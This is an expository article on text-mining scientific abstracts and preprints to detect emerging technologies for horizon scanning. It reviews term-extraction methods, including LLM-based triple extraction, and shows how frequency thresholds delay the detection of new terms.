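# Detecting emerging technologies by text-mining scientific abstracts

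## What horizon scanners look for in scientific abstracts

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Government analysts use it to monitor political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental trends. *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*, the Government Analysis Function's guide for British civil servants, lists academic research, media reports and expert interviews among their sources. Scanning is part of foresight. *Key concepts*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, distinguishes foresight, which explores several possible futures, from forecasting, which predicts how the future will turn out. Scans for new technology now rely partly on software that counts the terms in large collections of papers and picks out those that may name a technology few people have heard of yet.

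By 2016 every Whitehall department did some horizon scanning, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016). Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, also list Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, the US Forest Service, public-health bodies that watch for outbreaks, and a group of conservation scientists who run a scan every year. These organisations use scans to inform different decisions. For the European Commission, whose in-house science service is the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the decisions concern support for strategic industries, the direction of research and the preparation of regulation, according to *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025). Wintle and colleagues say that the choice of what to act on comes after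 the scan, and acknowledge that useful findings may go unused, especially when no policymaker asked for them.

Horizon scanners also distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for issues nobody has listed yet, from issue-centred scanning, which gathers more evidence on known ones. Term counts can serve either purpose, but exploration is much harder because analysts cannot search for a technology whose name they do not know.

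### Emerging technologies and weak signals

Researchers long had no agreed definition of an emerging technology. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, analysed the definitions in 12 earlier studies and used them to develop one based on five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity.

A radically novel technology serves its purpose by a different basic principle from its predecessors, as electric cars do compared with combustion-engine cars. An old technology can also be radically novel in a new setting. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and became radically novel again when people used it to transmit voices, and later data. Growth, in papers, people or firms, has to be fast relative to other technologies in the same domain. Coherence means that the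 technology has moved past a loose idea and has an identity separate from its parent fields, with a community working on it. Signs of coherence include a falling number of competing names and a settled abbreviation. The impact can be narrow, as with a diagnostic test that changes the treatment of a single disease. Most of the impact is still in the future, so nobody can yet assign firm probabilities to the outcomes (uncertainty), and different groups may not agree on what the technology is for (ambiguity).

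Of the 12 studies, nine mention impact, seven uncertainty, three growth and two novelty. Yet researchers who measure science have mostly tracked growth and novelty and, as Rotolo and colleagues observe, seem to take impact for granted. A list of fast-growing terms therefore covers part of the definition, and arguably the part that policymakers care about least.

The attributes also peak at different times. Before a technology emerges, its novelty is high, but the community is scattered and growth is slow or has not begun. Once growth takes off, the novelty is already fading. Rotolo and colleagues conclude that when a technology is emerging now, its growth does not yet show in publications or patents, so indicators built on them cannot detect it. Preprints, which authors make public before peer review, help a little because they appear sooner, but a term still has to appear in a document before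 anyone can count it.

"Weak signal" is the older and looser term. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, trace it to the strategy scholar Igor Ansoff, who wrote in 1975, after the oil embargo had caught governments and firms unprepared. Ansoff and those who followed used it to mean information about an emerging development with a likely future impact, and expected the signal to grow stronger as more became known. Van Veen and Ortt found 68 different descriptions in the later literature, the most common of which appeared five times. They propose defining a signal's weakness as its distance from the observer's frame of reference. For example, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft saw the launch of the first iPhone but dismissed the phone as too expensive, unaware of the subscription model that would spread the cost.

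Text miners use "weak signal" more narrowly, to mean an early, low-volume sign of a development that may grow. Software can establish that a term is rare in the literature, but not that it is far from what a given reader already knows, as the broader sense requires. A term that appears in 30 papers may be familiar to the 30 groups who wrote them.

### From expert panels to text

Horizon scanners traditionally use expert panels. Wintle and colleagues describe the version that conservation scientists use. About 25 experts spend several months reading and asking around, and each anonymously submits two to five candidate issues. The group scores the issues, checks a shortlist, debates it at a workshop and scores it again, then publishes the top 15. Panels can find unpublished work that no database holds, but they take a lot of work and reflect their members' interests.

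No panel can read all the scientific literature. In *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, Murdick (2010) estimated that there were about 55 million indexed publications in English alone, and that analysts needed months to assess a single technical area.

Citation counts can handle the volume but arrive late, because citing papers must first be written, accepted and indexed. Rotolo and colleagues therefore judge methods that depend on future citations to be more sensitive to time than methods that use a document's contents on the day it appears. Citation practice also differs between patent offices. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues note in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents* that Chinese patents lack references to prior art. The text of these patents can still be analysed like that of any other patent.

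Researchers have used words as evidence since at least 1983, when Michel Callon and colleagues introduced co-word analysis. They linked keywords that occur in the same documents and treated the resulting clusters as research areas. By 1995 Alan Porter and Michael Detampel were counting keywords in abstracts and fitting growth curves to the counts.

IARPA (2011), the research agency of the American intelligence services, then announced a multi-year programme to do this for all of science at once. The programme, described in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, was based on the premise that technical emergence "leaves discernible traces" in the public literature. Murdick, who managed it, wanted software that would cover every technical area within 24 hours of computing, using full texts in several languages, and show analysts the evidence for each area it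 nominated. The target was for experts to find more than 80% of the top-ranked areas worth reviewing.

The model cases were historical. One was DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Murdick's timeline for them starts with a patent application in 1989, followed by a paper in *Science* in 1991 and a commercial chip in 1994. Papers then spread from molecular biology into cancer research, computer science and statistics. This case shows that an emerging technology can leave a trail, but it does not show whether anyone in 1991 could have distinguished that trail from the many that led nowhere. The programme's plan therefore called for negative cases as well.

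BAE Systems led one of the FUSE teams, which included Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to Rensselaer's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012). Babko-Malaya and colleagues at BAE built a system that used more than 200 indicators to forecast which terms in patents would rise sharply in use over the next three years. In Chinese patents, it identified 47% of the terms that did rise sharply, and 61% of the terms it flagged did so. Its results for English patents were weaker. These figures do not directly show whether the system met the 80% target, which concerned expert judgment, because a fashionable phrase can become more common with no technology behind it. By December 2020, IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* page listed FUSE under past research.

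In Europe, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) began publishing lists of weak signals. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019) reported 256, among them borophene (a sheet of boron one atom thick) and 5G security. *Technologies at a very early stage of development* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021) gave 75 for 2020. The JRC counted 93 for 2021, and the 2024 edition has 221. These totals are a poor guide to the pace of invention because the methods differed. The 2019 list was screened by hand, while the 2024 list came from separate searches on chosen topics such as energy and quantum computing.

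### Four kinds of raw material

A corpus is a collection of texts treated as data, and the choice of corpus determines how early a signal can appear. arXiv, an open archive of preprints, is the fastest of the common sources. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* because papers appear after only brief moderation, authors assign each paper to a subject category, and anyone can download the full texts in bulk. However, arXiv does not peer-review papers, and its coverage is strong in physics, mathematics and computing but thin in other fields.

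Scopus, Elsevier's database, has broader coverage, with peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings from across the sciences, but it is slower to include new research. The JRC's 2024 search for signals used Scopus records that ended in June 2023. PubMed, the American index of biomedical papers, is the only one with a controlled vocabulary (Medical Subject Headings) that gives each concept a single name. This helps with a new technology only after curators have created a heading for it.

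Sternfeld and colleagues infer that preprints give earlier warning of new technologies than patents, which show what applicants hope to sell. They found that terms related to large language models (LLMs) surged in preprints around the end of 2022 but in US patent applications only in mid-2024. However, the US patent office normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months after filing, which is about the length of the gap. If the counts go by publication date, much of the delay may come from this confidentiality period rather than from inventors filing later.

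With any of these sources, scanners can mine either abstracts or full texts. In an abstract, authors have 200 words or so to name what they most want readers to notice, so a term that appears there is more likely to be the subject of the work than a passing mention. Abstracts are also similar in form and available for papers behind a paywall. Full texts hold the methods, equipment, data, funding sources and discussion of earlier work, all of which Murdick hoped to exploit. A new laboratory technique may spread through methods sections for some time before authors mention it in abstracts. But full texts also contain far more noise and are hard to obtain at scale. Even the BAE system, built for a programme devoted to full text, had only abstracts for its roughly 40 million journal and conference records.

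### Document frequency

The basic measurement is document frequency, the number of documents in a corpus that contain a term. Dividing it by the total number of documents, *N*, gives a share:

share(*t*) = df(*t*) / *N*

Take a corpus of four invented abstracts, cut down to a sentence each:

1. A diffusion model designs protein binders.
2. We train a diffusion model on crystal structures and compare the diffusion model with an older method.
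3. We describe a method for measuring sea ice from orbit.
4. A perovskite solar cell survives 1,000 hours of heat.

| Term | Total mentions | Document frequency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffusion model | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| method | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| protein binder | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| perovskite solar cell | 1 | 1 | 25% |

The second abstract mentions the diffusion model twice but adds only one to the term's document frequency, so a single paper cannot create an apparent trend by repeating a term it coined. If next year's corpus has eight abstracts and three mention diffusion models, the count will have risen from two to three, but the share will have fallen from 50% to 37.5%. Whether the term is "growing" therefore depends on which figure the analyst uses.

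The table also shows that counting alone is not enough. "Diffusion model" and "method" have the same document frequency, but only "diffusion model" names a technology. The perovskite cell, which might be the most important item in the corpus, ranks last with a count of one. Simple counts are still useful, though. In *Evaluating technological emergence using text analytics*, Ranaei, Suominen and colleagues compared a count-based method with two more elaborate ones on the history of LEDs and flash memory. They found that the count-based method gave the most detailed picture of what was emerging and when.

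### A pipeline from start to finish

Sternfeld and colleagues, in work published in October 2025, apply most of the usual filters in sequence, which makes their method a convenient example. The team comes from HES-SO, a Swiss university of applied sciences, and the Cyber-Defence Campus of the Swiss defence procurement agency. They try to find transformative technologies by looking for convergence, in which formerly separate fields come to rely on a shared technical base. The team was motivated by the rise of LLMs. By their account, the term "LLM" emerged in 2019, ChatGPT was famous within about three years, and a year after ChatGPT's release large bibliographic platforms still had no subject terms for many of the underlying technologies.

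The data are 278,625 arXiv preprints from five categories in machine learning, artificial intelligence, language and information retrieval, and 9,793 US patent applications. The patents run from 2018 to 2024; for the preprints, the paper gives the starting year as 2017 in one place and 2018 in another. The steps run as follows:

1. Software converts each document to plain text, strips out citations and spells out abbreviations.
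2. A small language model, Llama 3, extracts "triples", short statements made up of a subject, a verb and an object.
3. A clean-up routine reduces words to their base forms and discards triples with overlong subjects or objects.
4. A frequency threshold removes triples whose terms occur in too few papers.
5. A comparison with the Gutenberg collection of books removes triples made of general vocabulary.
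6. An entropy filter removes terms that occur across many research fields.
7. A keyword extractor takes up to ten key terms from each abstract in the chosen domain, here LLMs.
8. "Noun stapling", the team's name for grouping variants of a term, gathers the key terms into topics and assigns the triples to them.
9. A graph joins the topics, with the triples as links.
10. Trend lines and a measure of overlap show which topics grow and which pairs draw together.

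Most steps use full texts, but the key terms are chosen from abstracts. The preprints yield 20.8 million triples, but the topics come from the abstracts of just 4,182 papers, so a technique mentioned only in methods sections has little chance of becoming a topic. The paper reports 53,337 key terms from those abstracts, which seems inconsistent with its limit of ten per abstract, or 41,820 in total.

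The choice of data matters more. Sternfeld and colleagues picked the arXiv categories and years to match the convergence that produced LLMs, and kept only patent applications that name LLMs in the title or abstract. The exercise therefore maps the parts of a technology already known to have emerged. It does not test whether the same steps, run in 2018 on all of arXiv, would have ranked language models near the top. The team leaves validation of the technologies it identified to future research.

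## Extracting candidate terms from the text

Software must identify which strings of words in a text are terms before anyone can count them. Recall measures the share of the correct terms that the software finds, and precision measures the share of its output that is correct. Recall matters more to horizon scanners at this stage because later filters can remove useless phrases but cannot recover a technology's name that extraction missed.

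The abstract of *LLM Agents Improve Semantic Code Search* (Jain, Sam and colleagues, 2024) shows how much extraction methods differ. It presents RepoRift, a tool that finds program code from a description in ordinary language. A language model first looks up background on the code and adds it to the user's query, which is an application of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Code search is an old task, so the useful term to extract from this abstract is RAG, which Sternfeld and colleagues single out as an emerging technology as of the end of 2024.

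| Method | Some of the terms it yields | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | semantic code search; on the; that RepoRift significantly | illustration |
| Noun phrases | RepoRift; CodeSearchNet dataset; user prompts; existing methods | illustration |
| Yake | code search; retrieval augmented generation | illustration |
| KeyBERT | semantic code search; code retrieval; code retrieval systems; enhance code retrieval | published output |
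| Named entities (news categories) | GitHub; RepoRift | illustration |
| Topic model (LDA) | retrieval; information; context; rag; code; generation | published output |
| Triples | (agent; enhance; user query); (RepoRift; outperform; existing method) | illustration |

The published output comes from Sternfeld and colleagues, who happened to use this abstract in a comparison.

### Word sequences and noun phrases

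The simplest method takes every run of *n* consecutive words, known as an n-gram. A sentence of *w* words contains *w* − *n* + 1 of them. The 13-word passage "Experimental results on the CodeSearchNet dataset demonstrate that RepoRift significantly outperforms existing methods" in the abstract yields 13 single words, 12 pairs and 11 triplets, or 36 candidates. The whole abstract yields more than 450. Recall is nearly perfect for names of up to three words, but almost all the candidates are junk.

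The RAKE algorithm cuts the text at punctuation and at function words such as "the" and "of", then scores the runs of words between them. This removes phrases such as "on the" but keeps any unbroken run of content words, even one containing a verb. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (Marwitz, Colsmann et al., 2025), RAKE's output for an abstract about recovering metals from a used catalyst included "leaching residue revealed" and "results show".

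Noun-phrase extraction uses grammar instead. A parser labels each word's part of speech and keeps nouns together with the words that modify them. The 13-word passage then yields just four candidates: "experimental results", "CodeSearchNet dataset", "RepoRift" and "existing methods". The parser can label "RepoRift" as a noun without a definition of it, which is useful when the aim is to find things nobody has heard of. However, grammar cannot distinguish a dataset's name from a stock phrase like "existing methods", so this method depends heavily on the filters that follow.

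### Keyphrase scores

Keyphrase extractors rank the candidates in a document and keep the best few. Yake, which Ricardo Campos and colleagues published in 2020, needs no training data and works from the document alone. It gives each word a score *S* based on capital letters, position in the text, frequency, the variety of neighbouring words and the number of sentences that contain it. Low scores are good. The score of a phrase combines those of its words:

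score(phrase) = ∏ *S*(word) / [count(phrase) × (1 + ∑ *S*(word))]

Jain and colleagues open their abstract with "Code Search" and write "Retrieval Augmented Generation" with capitals, so both phrases should do well.

KeyBERT relies on meaning. A language model converts the whole abstract and each candidate phrase into vectors, called embeddings, that lie close together when the texts are similar. KeyBERT then ranks the phrases by the cosine of the angle between the phrase's vector *p* and the document's vector *d*:

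score(phrase) = (*p* · *d*) / (|*p*| |*d*|)

Three of the four KeyBERT terms in the table are variants of "code retrieval", one of which includes a verb. RAG is absent, which may be because the formula scores phrases by their closeness to the abstract as a whole. The closest phrase tends to be the abstract's main subject, here code search, while a technique applied to that subject scores lower. New techniques often first spread this way, as components of work on older problems.

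### Named entities and topics

Named-entity recognition finds names in text and assigns each to a category from a fixed list. Many models were trained on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories in which annotators marked people, organisations, places and other named entities. Such a model might pick out GitHub and RepoRift, but it has no category for a technique like RAG. Models built for science use categories such as method, task and dataset, and can find RAG if their training data contain enough similar examples.

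Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) starts from the whole corpus. It treats each document as a mixture of *K* topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary:

*p*(word | document) = ∑ *p*(word | topic) × *p*(topic | document)

The sum runs over the *K* topics. The software estimates both sets of probabilities from which words occur together, and the most probable words in each topic stand for it. The analyst has to choose *K* beforehand. With 20 topics and 4,000 abstracts, a technology that appears in 30 abstracts is unlikely to get its own topic.

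Sternfeld and colleagues compared KeyBERT with LDA and non-negative matrix factorisation, which also splits word counts into topics, on their 4,182 abstracts about large language models. They tried 20 topics and then 50, and allowed terms of up to three words. Both topic models still produced mostly general single words such as "tasks" and "data", while KeyBERT produced phrases like "visual question answering". For a paper on building ontologies, which are formal maps of concepts, the topic models returned "github" and "https", presumably from a link to the code. The team chose KeyBERT because its terms were more specific.

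That choice makes sense for labelling the parts of a known field, but the evidence for it is word clouds and a side-by-side reading of five random papers. For one of the five, the code-search abstract, both topic models kept "rag" but KeyBERT's listed terms did not include it.

A language model can make topics easier to read. Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling*, grouped 1,519 engineering articles from one journal by their embeddings and had GPT-4o-mini name and refine the groups. A manual check of a random sample of abstracts found 75.9% accuracy. The results are still broad themes, though, and the method puts less dominant articles in a category called "Other", where one would expect to find a weak signal.

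### Subject-verb-object triples

Prompting a language model for triples yields short statements as well as terms. Sternfeld and colleagues' final prompt specifies a format, excludes pronouns and generic nouns, and includes three worked examples. The model can use the surrounding text to decide what a phrase refers to, which is not possible with a list of n-grams.

The ten most frequent verbs in the final graph account for 22.7% of the links, but most, such as "use", "have" and "propose", are too general to be informative. The team therefore based its trend analysis on the subjects and objects, so extracting full triples was a rather laborious way to collect noun phrases. "Outperform" is more useful because its 21,206 links each connect a better-performing technique to a worse one, so an analyst can see which techniques authors most often report beating.

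### Cleaning the candidates

The same term appears in many forms, so software standardises the candidates before counting them. After spelling out abbreviations, Sternfeld and colleagues convert everything to lower case, remove function words and stray symbols, and reduce nouns and verbs to their base forms, so that "embedding models" and "embedding model" count as one term. They also discard any triple whose subject or object has more than six words.

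They set the limit at six words after reading 50 random subjects and objects of each length from one word to ten. Above six words they found no clear names, only clauses such as "weights do not move far from initialization". The limit still allows some six-word phrases that are not names, such as "detecting misinformation at an early stage", along with real classes of product, such as "security information and event management system". Since most subjects and objects have one or two words, the limit removes only a small fraction of them.

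A second rule deletes words of fewer than three characters, such as "et" and "al". The team accepts that this also deletes two-letter abbreviations that the software failed to expand. For example, "5G security", which the JRC listed as a weak signal in 2019, would become "security".

Chemical names are especially easy to damage. In the RAKE output of Marwitz and colleagues, composites of Nb/Nb5Si3 (niobium and a niobium silicide) appear as "nbnbsi composites". Cleaning can also miss errors. Sternfeld and colleagues' list of frequent key terms includes truncated terms such as "machine transla" and "language understandin".

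### Why small models did badly on arXiv papers

Würsch, Kucharavy and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Sternfeld's, compared 16 ready-made extractors in *LLMs Perform Poorly at Concept Extraction in Cyber-security Research Literature* (2023). They used arXiv computer-science preprints up to September 2021, from two subject listings close to cybersecurity and six others for contrast. The extractors covered nouns, keyphrases and named entities. Most relied on language models with 110 to 350 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, while Yake and one noun extractor used no language model.

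Würsch and colleagues had no hand-labelled answers, so they could not calculate precision or recall. They first measured how similar the terms from different extractors were. Models that shared a base architecture and training data returned much the same terms, so the long list of available models offered little real choice. They then plotted the terms from 100 papers per listing to see whether cybersecurity terms would separate from those of other listings, such as logic or complexity theory. The terms mostly did not separate, and the neat clusters that did appear consisted of theorem names and numbering conventions.

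Their proposed explanation is that most of the models had been trained on general text, above all the CoNLL-2003 news stories. Later work supports this. *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites models with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9 on CoNLL-2003, but notes that accuracy falls when general models are applied to specialist text. In *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (2026), SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, recognised scientific entities better than two general models did.

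But training on newswire cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the 16 extractors was trained on computing abstracts and its terms did not form clear clusters either. Würsch and colleagues attribute this to the age of those abstracts, which date from 1998 to 2002. The plots may also be partly responsible, since the team found that they changed drastically with the choice of embedding and that some embeddings could not represent many of the terms.

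Nouns looked more promising, so the team built its own extractor. The software finds compound nouns, drops those that occur fewer than three times in the corpus, and compares the rest with books. The surviving terms did cluster by subject. Würsch and colleagues also give a good reason to avoid entity recognisers when looking for new technology. A cybersecurity recogniser they discuss handles seven fixed types of entity and struggles with names that are rare in its training data. Someone would have to keep labelling new technologies for it, which defeats the purpose of finding technologies that nobody has labelled.

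However, the comparison was slightly uneven because only the team's own nouns went through the book filter, so it is better evidence for noun extraction with a filter than for noun extraction alone.

### Rules against Llama

Sternfeld and colleagues tested methods for extracting triples (subject, verb and object) on a set of 547 that were labelled by hand. The triples came from 100 passages of 15 lines in one survey of large language models, and a fifth of the passages were held back for testing. Their rule-based method uses a small neural network to select sentences that make a claim, then finds the triples with the grammar rules of the software library spaCy. The main alternative was the language model Llama-3-8B, which read the full passage.

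| Method | Triples per passage | Correct format | Not found in the source | Seconds per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labelling | 8.1 | 100% | 7.2% | – |
| Rules (spaCy) | 3.9 | 100% | 0% | 0.013 |
| Llama, no examples | 8.0 | 10% | 0% | 0.097 |
| Llama, with examples | 15.3 | 100% | 7.9% | 0.104 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with examples | 13.4 | 30% | 29.8% | 0.102 |

The output has to follow a set format so that a program can read it. Without examples in the prompt, Llama rarely followed the format, and two similar models, Mistral and Starling, never did. Adding examples solved the problem for Llama and Starling. Further training on the labelled passages (fine-tuning) then made Llama worse. The team suspects the developers had already tuned these models so heavily that more training degraded them.

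The fourth column is a check for hallucination, meaning content that is not in the text. The software looks for each subject and object in the source passage, allowing up to two single-character edits for differences in spelling. Human annotators failed this check 7.2% of the time because they had changed word endings, so Llama's 7.9% is close to the human rate. When three edits are allowed, Llama's figure drops to 0.6%. The check does not test the verb, so a triple that joins two real terms with a false claim would pass.

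Llama with examples took eight times as long per line as the rules, which the paper rounds to ten. Sternfeld and colleagues accepted the slower speed because Llama produced almost four times as many triples. But if annotators found 8.1 triples per passage, at most 53% of Llama's 15.3 can match a hand-labelled one. The rules, with 3.9, can recover at most 48% of the labelled triples. The paper reports neither precision nor recall, so we don't know how close either method comes to these limits. Llama is still the more sensible choice for a scanner who puts recall first, provided the later filters can handle the extra triples.

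### What larger models changed

Marwitz and colleagues tested term quality more directly. They labelled 100 materials-science abstracts by hand and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on them. The model then labelled 100 more, and they corrected its mistakes and retrained it on all 200. The final model extracted 3.6 million concepts from 221,000 abstracts, about 16 per abstract, in roughly 160 hours of GPU time.

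They compared the model with KeyBERT, RAKE and SciSpacy, a scientific text-processing library, on five abstracts containing 138 concepts in total. RAKE had slightly higher recall, but about five of every six phrases it returned were irrelevant. The fine-tuned model had the best balance of precision and recall. Its errors were also less serious. When its terms differed from the annotators', they were usually relevant but too broad or too narrow, while the other methods often produced fragments such as "increase" and "317".

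The model can also produce terms that do not appear word for word in the text. For example, it extracted both "fully amorphous ribbon" and "partially amorphous ribbon" from "fully and partially amorphous ribbons", which a method that only copies strings from the text could not do. But it did not pick up core biology concepts, because all its training abstracts came from materials science. Someone scanning for new technologies who relied on it could miss a biological technique entering the field.

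Fine-tuning on the right subject can matter more than model size. In *Enhancing Automatic Term Extraction with Large Language Models via Syntactic Retrieval*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared prompted models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters with RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model that they trained for the task. On computational-linguistics text, with training data from the same field, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 87.4 and the best prompted model reached 80.7. The gap was much wider on gene names, at 88.5 to 53.8. When the examples came from different fields than the test text, the scores were nearly equal, at 61.2 and 60.2.

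The last result is the most relevant to horizon scanning because labelled examples from emerging fields are scarce. Both models missed more than 40% of the terms in that test. Part of the difficulty is deciding where a term ends. In a sentence about a "blood pressure measurement", an annotator might mark all three words or only the first two. Chun and colleagues reduced the problem slightly by choosing examples with similar grammar, such as a sentence about a "rotor speed reading" in which the marked term was "rotor speed".

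Results from 2026 are mixed on which models extract terms best. *Construction of a Battery Research Knowledge Graph using a Global Open Catalog* (2026) tested four keyphrase extraction models on 100 papers and chose GPT-3.5 over two models pretrained on battery research. In *Enhancing Academic Paper Recommendations Using Fine-Grained Knowledge Entities and Multifaceted Document Embeddings* (2026), a fine-tuned SciBERT model did better than GPT-3.5, whose output sometimes had an inconsistent structure and overlapping terms. *Enhancing Unsupervised Keyword Extraction in Academic Papers through Integrating Highlights with Abstract* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B largely beat GPT-4o-mini, and that adding the short highlights some journals print beside the abstract improved the keywords in nearly every configuration.

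All of these models are well behind the best of 2026. In *LitXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F1 of 0.97 or 0.98 on a related task, extracting the chemical compositions of materials from papers. Unlike a composition, though, a term often has no single correct answer. When three people marked the concepts in the five test abstracts of Marwitz and colleagues, their average pairwise agreement was only 0.345. None of the concepts they marked was wrong, but they differed on how much detail to include.

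## Frequency thresholds and the delay they cause

Extraction produces far more candidate terms than anyone can examine, and most of them occur only once or twice. Nearly every pipeline therefore has a frequency threshold, which is the minimum number of documents a term must appear in to stay in the analysis. The threshold removes a lot of junk, but it also excludes new technologies at first, because a new name starts out in a single paper.

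### Why most terms are rare

In the 1930s George Zipf observed that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

*f*(*r*) = *C* / *r*

The most common word has *C* uses, the next has half as many, and so on down to rank *C*, where words have one use each. Words with at least *n* uses are those ranked *C*/*n* or higher, so they make up 1/*n* of the vocabulary. The share with exactly *n* uses, as *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (2019) sets out, is therefore

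1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1)

Half of all distinct words are expected to occur only once, and a sixth twice. In *LScDC*, Süzen, Mirkes and Gorban (2019) found 974,238 distinct words in 1,673,824 abstracts from 2014, after removing function words and reducing the rest to their stems.

| Abstracts containing the word | Distinct words | Share | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 592,161 | 60.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 118,989 | 12.2% | 16.7% |
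| 3 | 54,193 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 32,032 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 5 or more | 176,863 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

The match is only approximate, partly because the law concerns the total uses of a term, while the table counts the abstracts that contain it. Corpus size also matters. *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2023) cites researchers who think the law holds exactly only for texts of a certain length.

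Author-chosen keywords are just as scattered. *Empirical analysis on a keyword-based semantic system* (2008) found that 64.8% of the distinct keywords in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) up to 2006 occurred only once. *Bibliometric analysis of the world scientific production in Chemical Engineering during 2000-2011* (2020) found that 92.6% of author keywords in that field appeared three times or fewer.

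Phrases are even rarer than single words, which matters because most technologies have names of more than one word. In *Generating the MEDLINE N-Gram Set*, Lu, Tormey and colleagues processed 22.4 million biomedical titles and abstracts and dropped any word or phrase used fewer than 30 times. They kept 3.7% of the distinct single words, 2.2% of the word pairs and 0.09% of the five-word sequences.

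Much of what a frequency threshold removes is worthless. When Süzen and colleagues looked up some of their rare words, they found surnames, Latin species names, French words and misspellings such as "gausian". They also cite an estimate that 38% of the 42,340 words in a collection of life-science abstracts were misspelled. They kept only words that appeared in more than ten abstracts, which cut the vocabulary by 89%. But they wanted to sort texts by subject, and very rare words help little with that. They cite a study of medical abstracts in which even a threshold of five was too high for picking out informative words.

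### The five-paper rule

Sternfeld and colleagues count words in a separate set of papers, the control corpus. It contains all papers from the last quarter of 2023, plus a sample of 400 papers a month from January 2015 to September 2023, or 42,000 in total. A paper counts towards a word only if it uses the word at least three times per page on average. Let *f*(*w*) be the number of such papers for word *w*. The software deletes a triple if

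*f*(*w*) < 5 for every word *w* in its subject, or for every word *w* in its object

The page requirement is strict, since a ten-page paper has to use the word 30 times. But the rule is lenient with phrases, because a phrase passes if just one of its words is common enough. "Retrieval augmented generation" could pass the day it was coined because of the word "generation". A new single word such as "borophene" has to reach five papers by itself. The delay therefore mainly affects newly coined words, including many names of materials and products.

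The filter removed 5.5% of the triples, but the share of distinct terms it removed may differ, because common terms recur in thousands of triples and rare ones in a handful. *Finding New Terminology in Very Large Corpora* reports that, for noun phrases in biomedical abstracts, requiring at least ten uses removed 94% of the distinct two-word phrases but only 29% of their occurrences.

Sternfeld and colleagues drew a random sample of 20 deleted subjects and objects. Most were author names, but the sample also included "laying fireplace" and "socratic inquiry". "Socratic inquiry" could be a method of questioning a language model, which may well interest someone scanning for new technologies. With one such term in a sample of 20, the true share among deleted terms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Deleted terms can only show whether the frequency floor is too high, though the team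 presents the sample as a check that it is not too low. They describe the filter's targets as terms "too rare to denote an established technology", a description that also fits the names of emerging technologies.

### How long the delay lasts

Suppose one paper contains a term, and the total number of papers that contain it doubles every *d* months. After *t* months there are 2^(*t*/*d*) papers, so the term reaches a floor of *k* papers after

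*t* = *d* × log₂ *k*

With a doubling time of six months and a floor of five, this gives 6 × 2.32, or about 14 months. Other combinations give the following delays, in months:

| Doubling time | Floor of 2 | Floor of 5 | Floor of 10 | Floor of 30 | Floor of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| 6 months | 6 | 14 | 20 | 29 | 41 |
| 12 months | 12 | 28 | 40 | 59 | 83 |
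| 24 months | 24 | 56 | 80 | 118 | 166 |

Doubling the frequency threshold delays detection by the time the literature takes to double, so the growth rate matters more than the exact threshold. If the literature on a material doubles every two years, it takes more than four and a half years to grow from one paper to five. The delay is shorter in fast-moving fields, but there is also less time to detect a technology before it becomes widely known. A 14-month delay would take up more than a third of the roughly three years between the emergence of the term "LLM" and ChatGPT's fame.

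The formula also assumes smooth growth, which is unrealistic for the first few papers. If each paper instead leads to new ones at random, and the expected total doubles every six months, a term would take 18 months on average to reach five papers. Nearly a quarter of terms would take more than two years.

Sampling adds to the delay. If a corpus contains only a share *q* of the relevant papers, *k* becomes *k*/*q* in the formula. Just three of the arXiv categories that Sternfeld and colleagues used received 4,225 papers in December 2023, so a sample of 400 would contain less than a tenth of the papers from such a month. If the corpus contains one relevant paper in ten, a term must appear in about 50 papers to reach a floor of five, and the delay rises from 14 months to 34. This does not affect terms still in heavy use at the end of 2023, because the control corpus contains every paper from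 that quarter.

### Floors in other methods

Published frequency thresholds vary widely. Gu and Krenn's *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) predicts which pairs of concepts will attract citations if researchers combine them. It keeps two-word concepts that appear in at least nine preprints and longer ones that appear in at least six. Lower thresholds for longer phrases make sense because they are less likely to recur by accident. *Finding New Terminology in Very Large Corpora* likewise sets thresholds of ten, eight and six uses for phrases of two, three and four words. Even so, only 0.8% of the distinct four-word phrases met the threshold, compared with 6.4% of the two-word ones.

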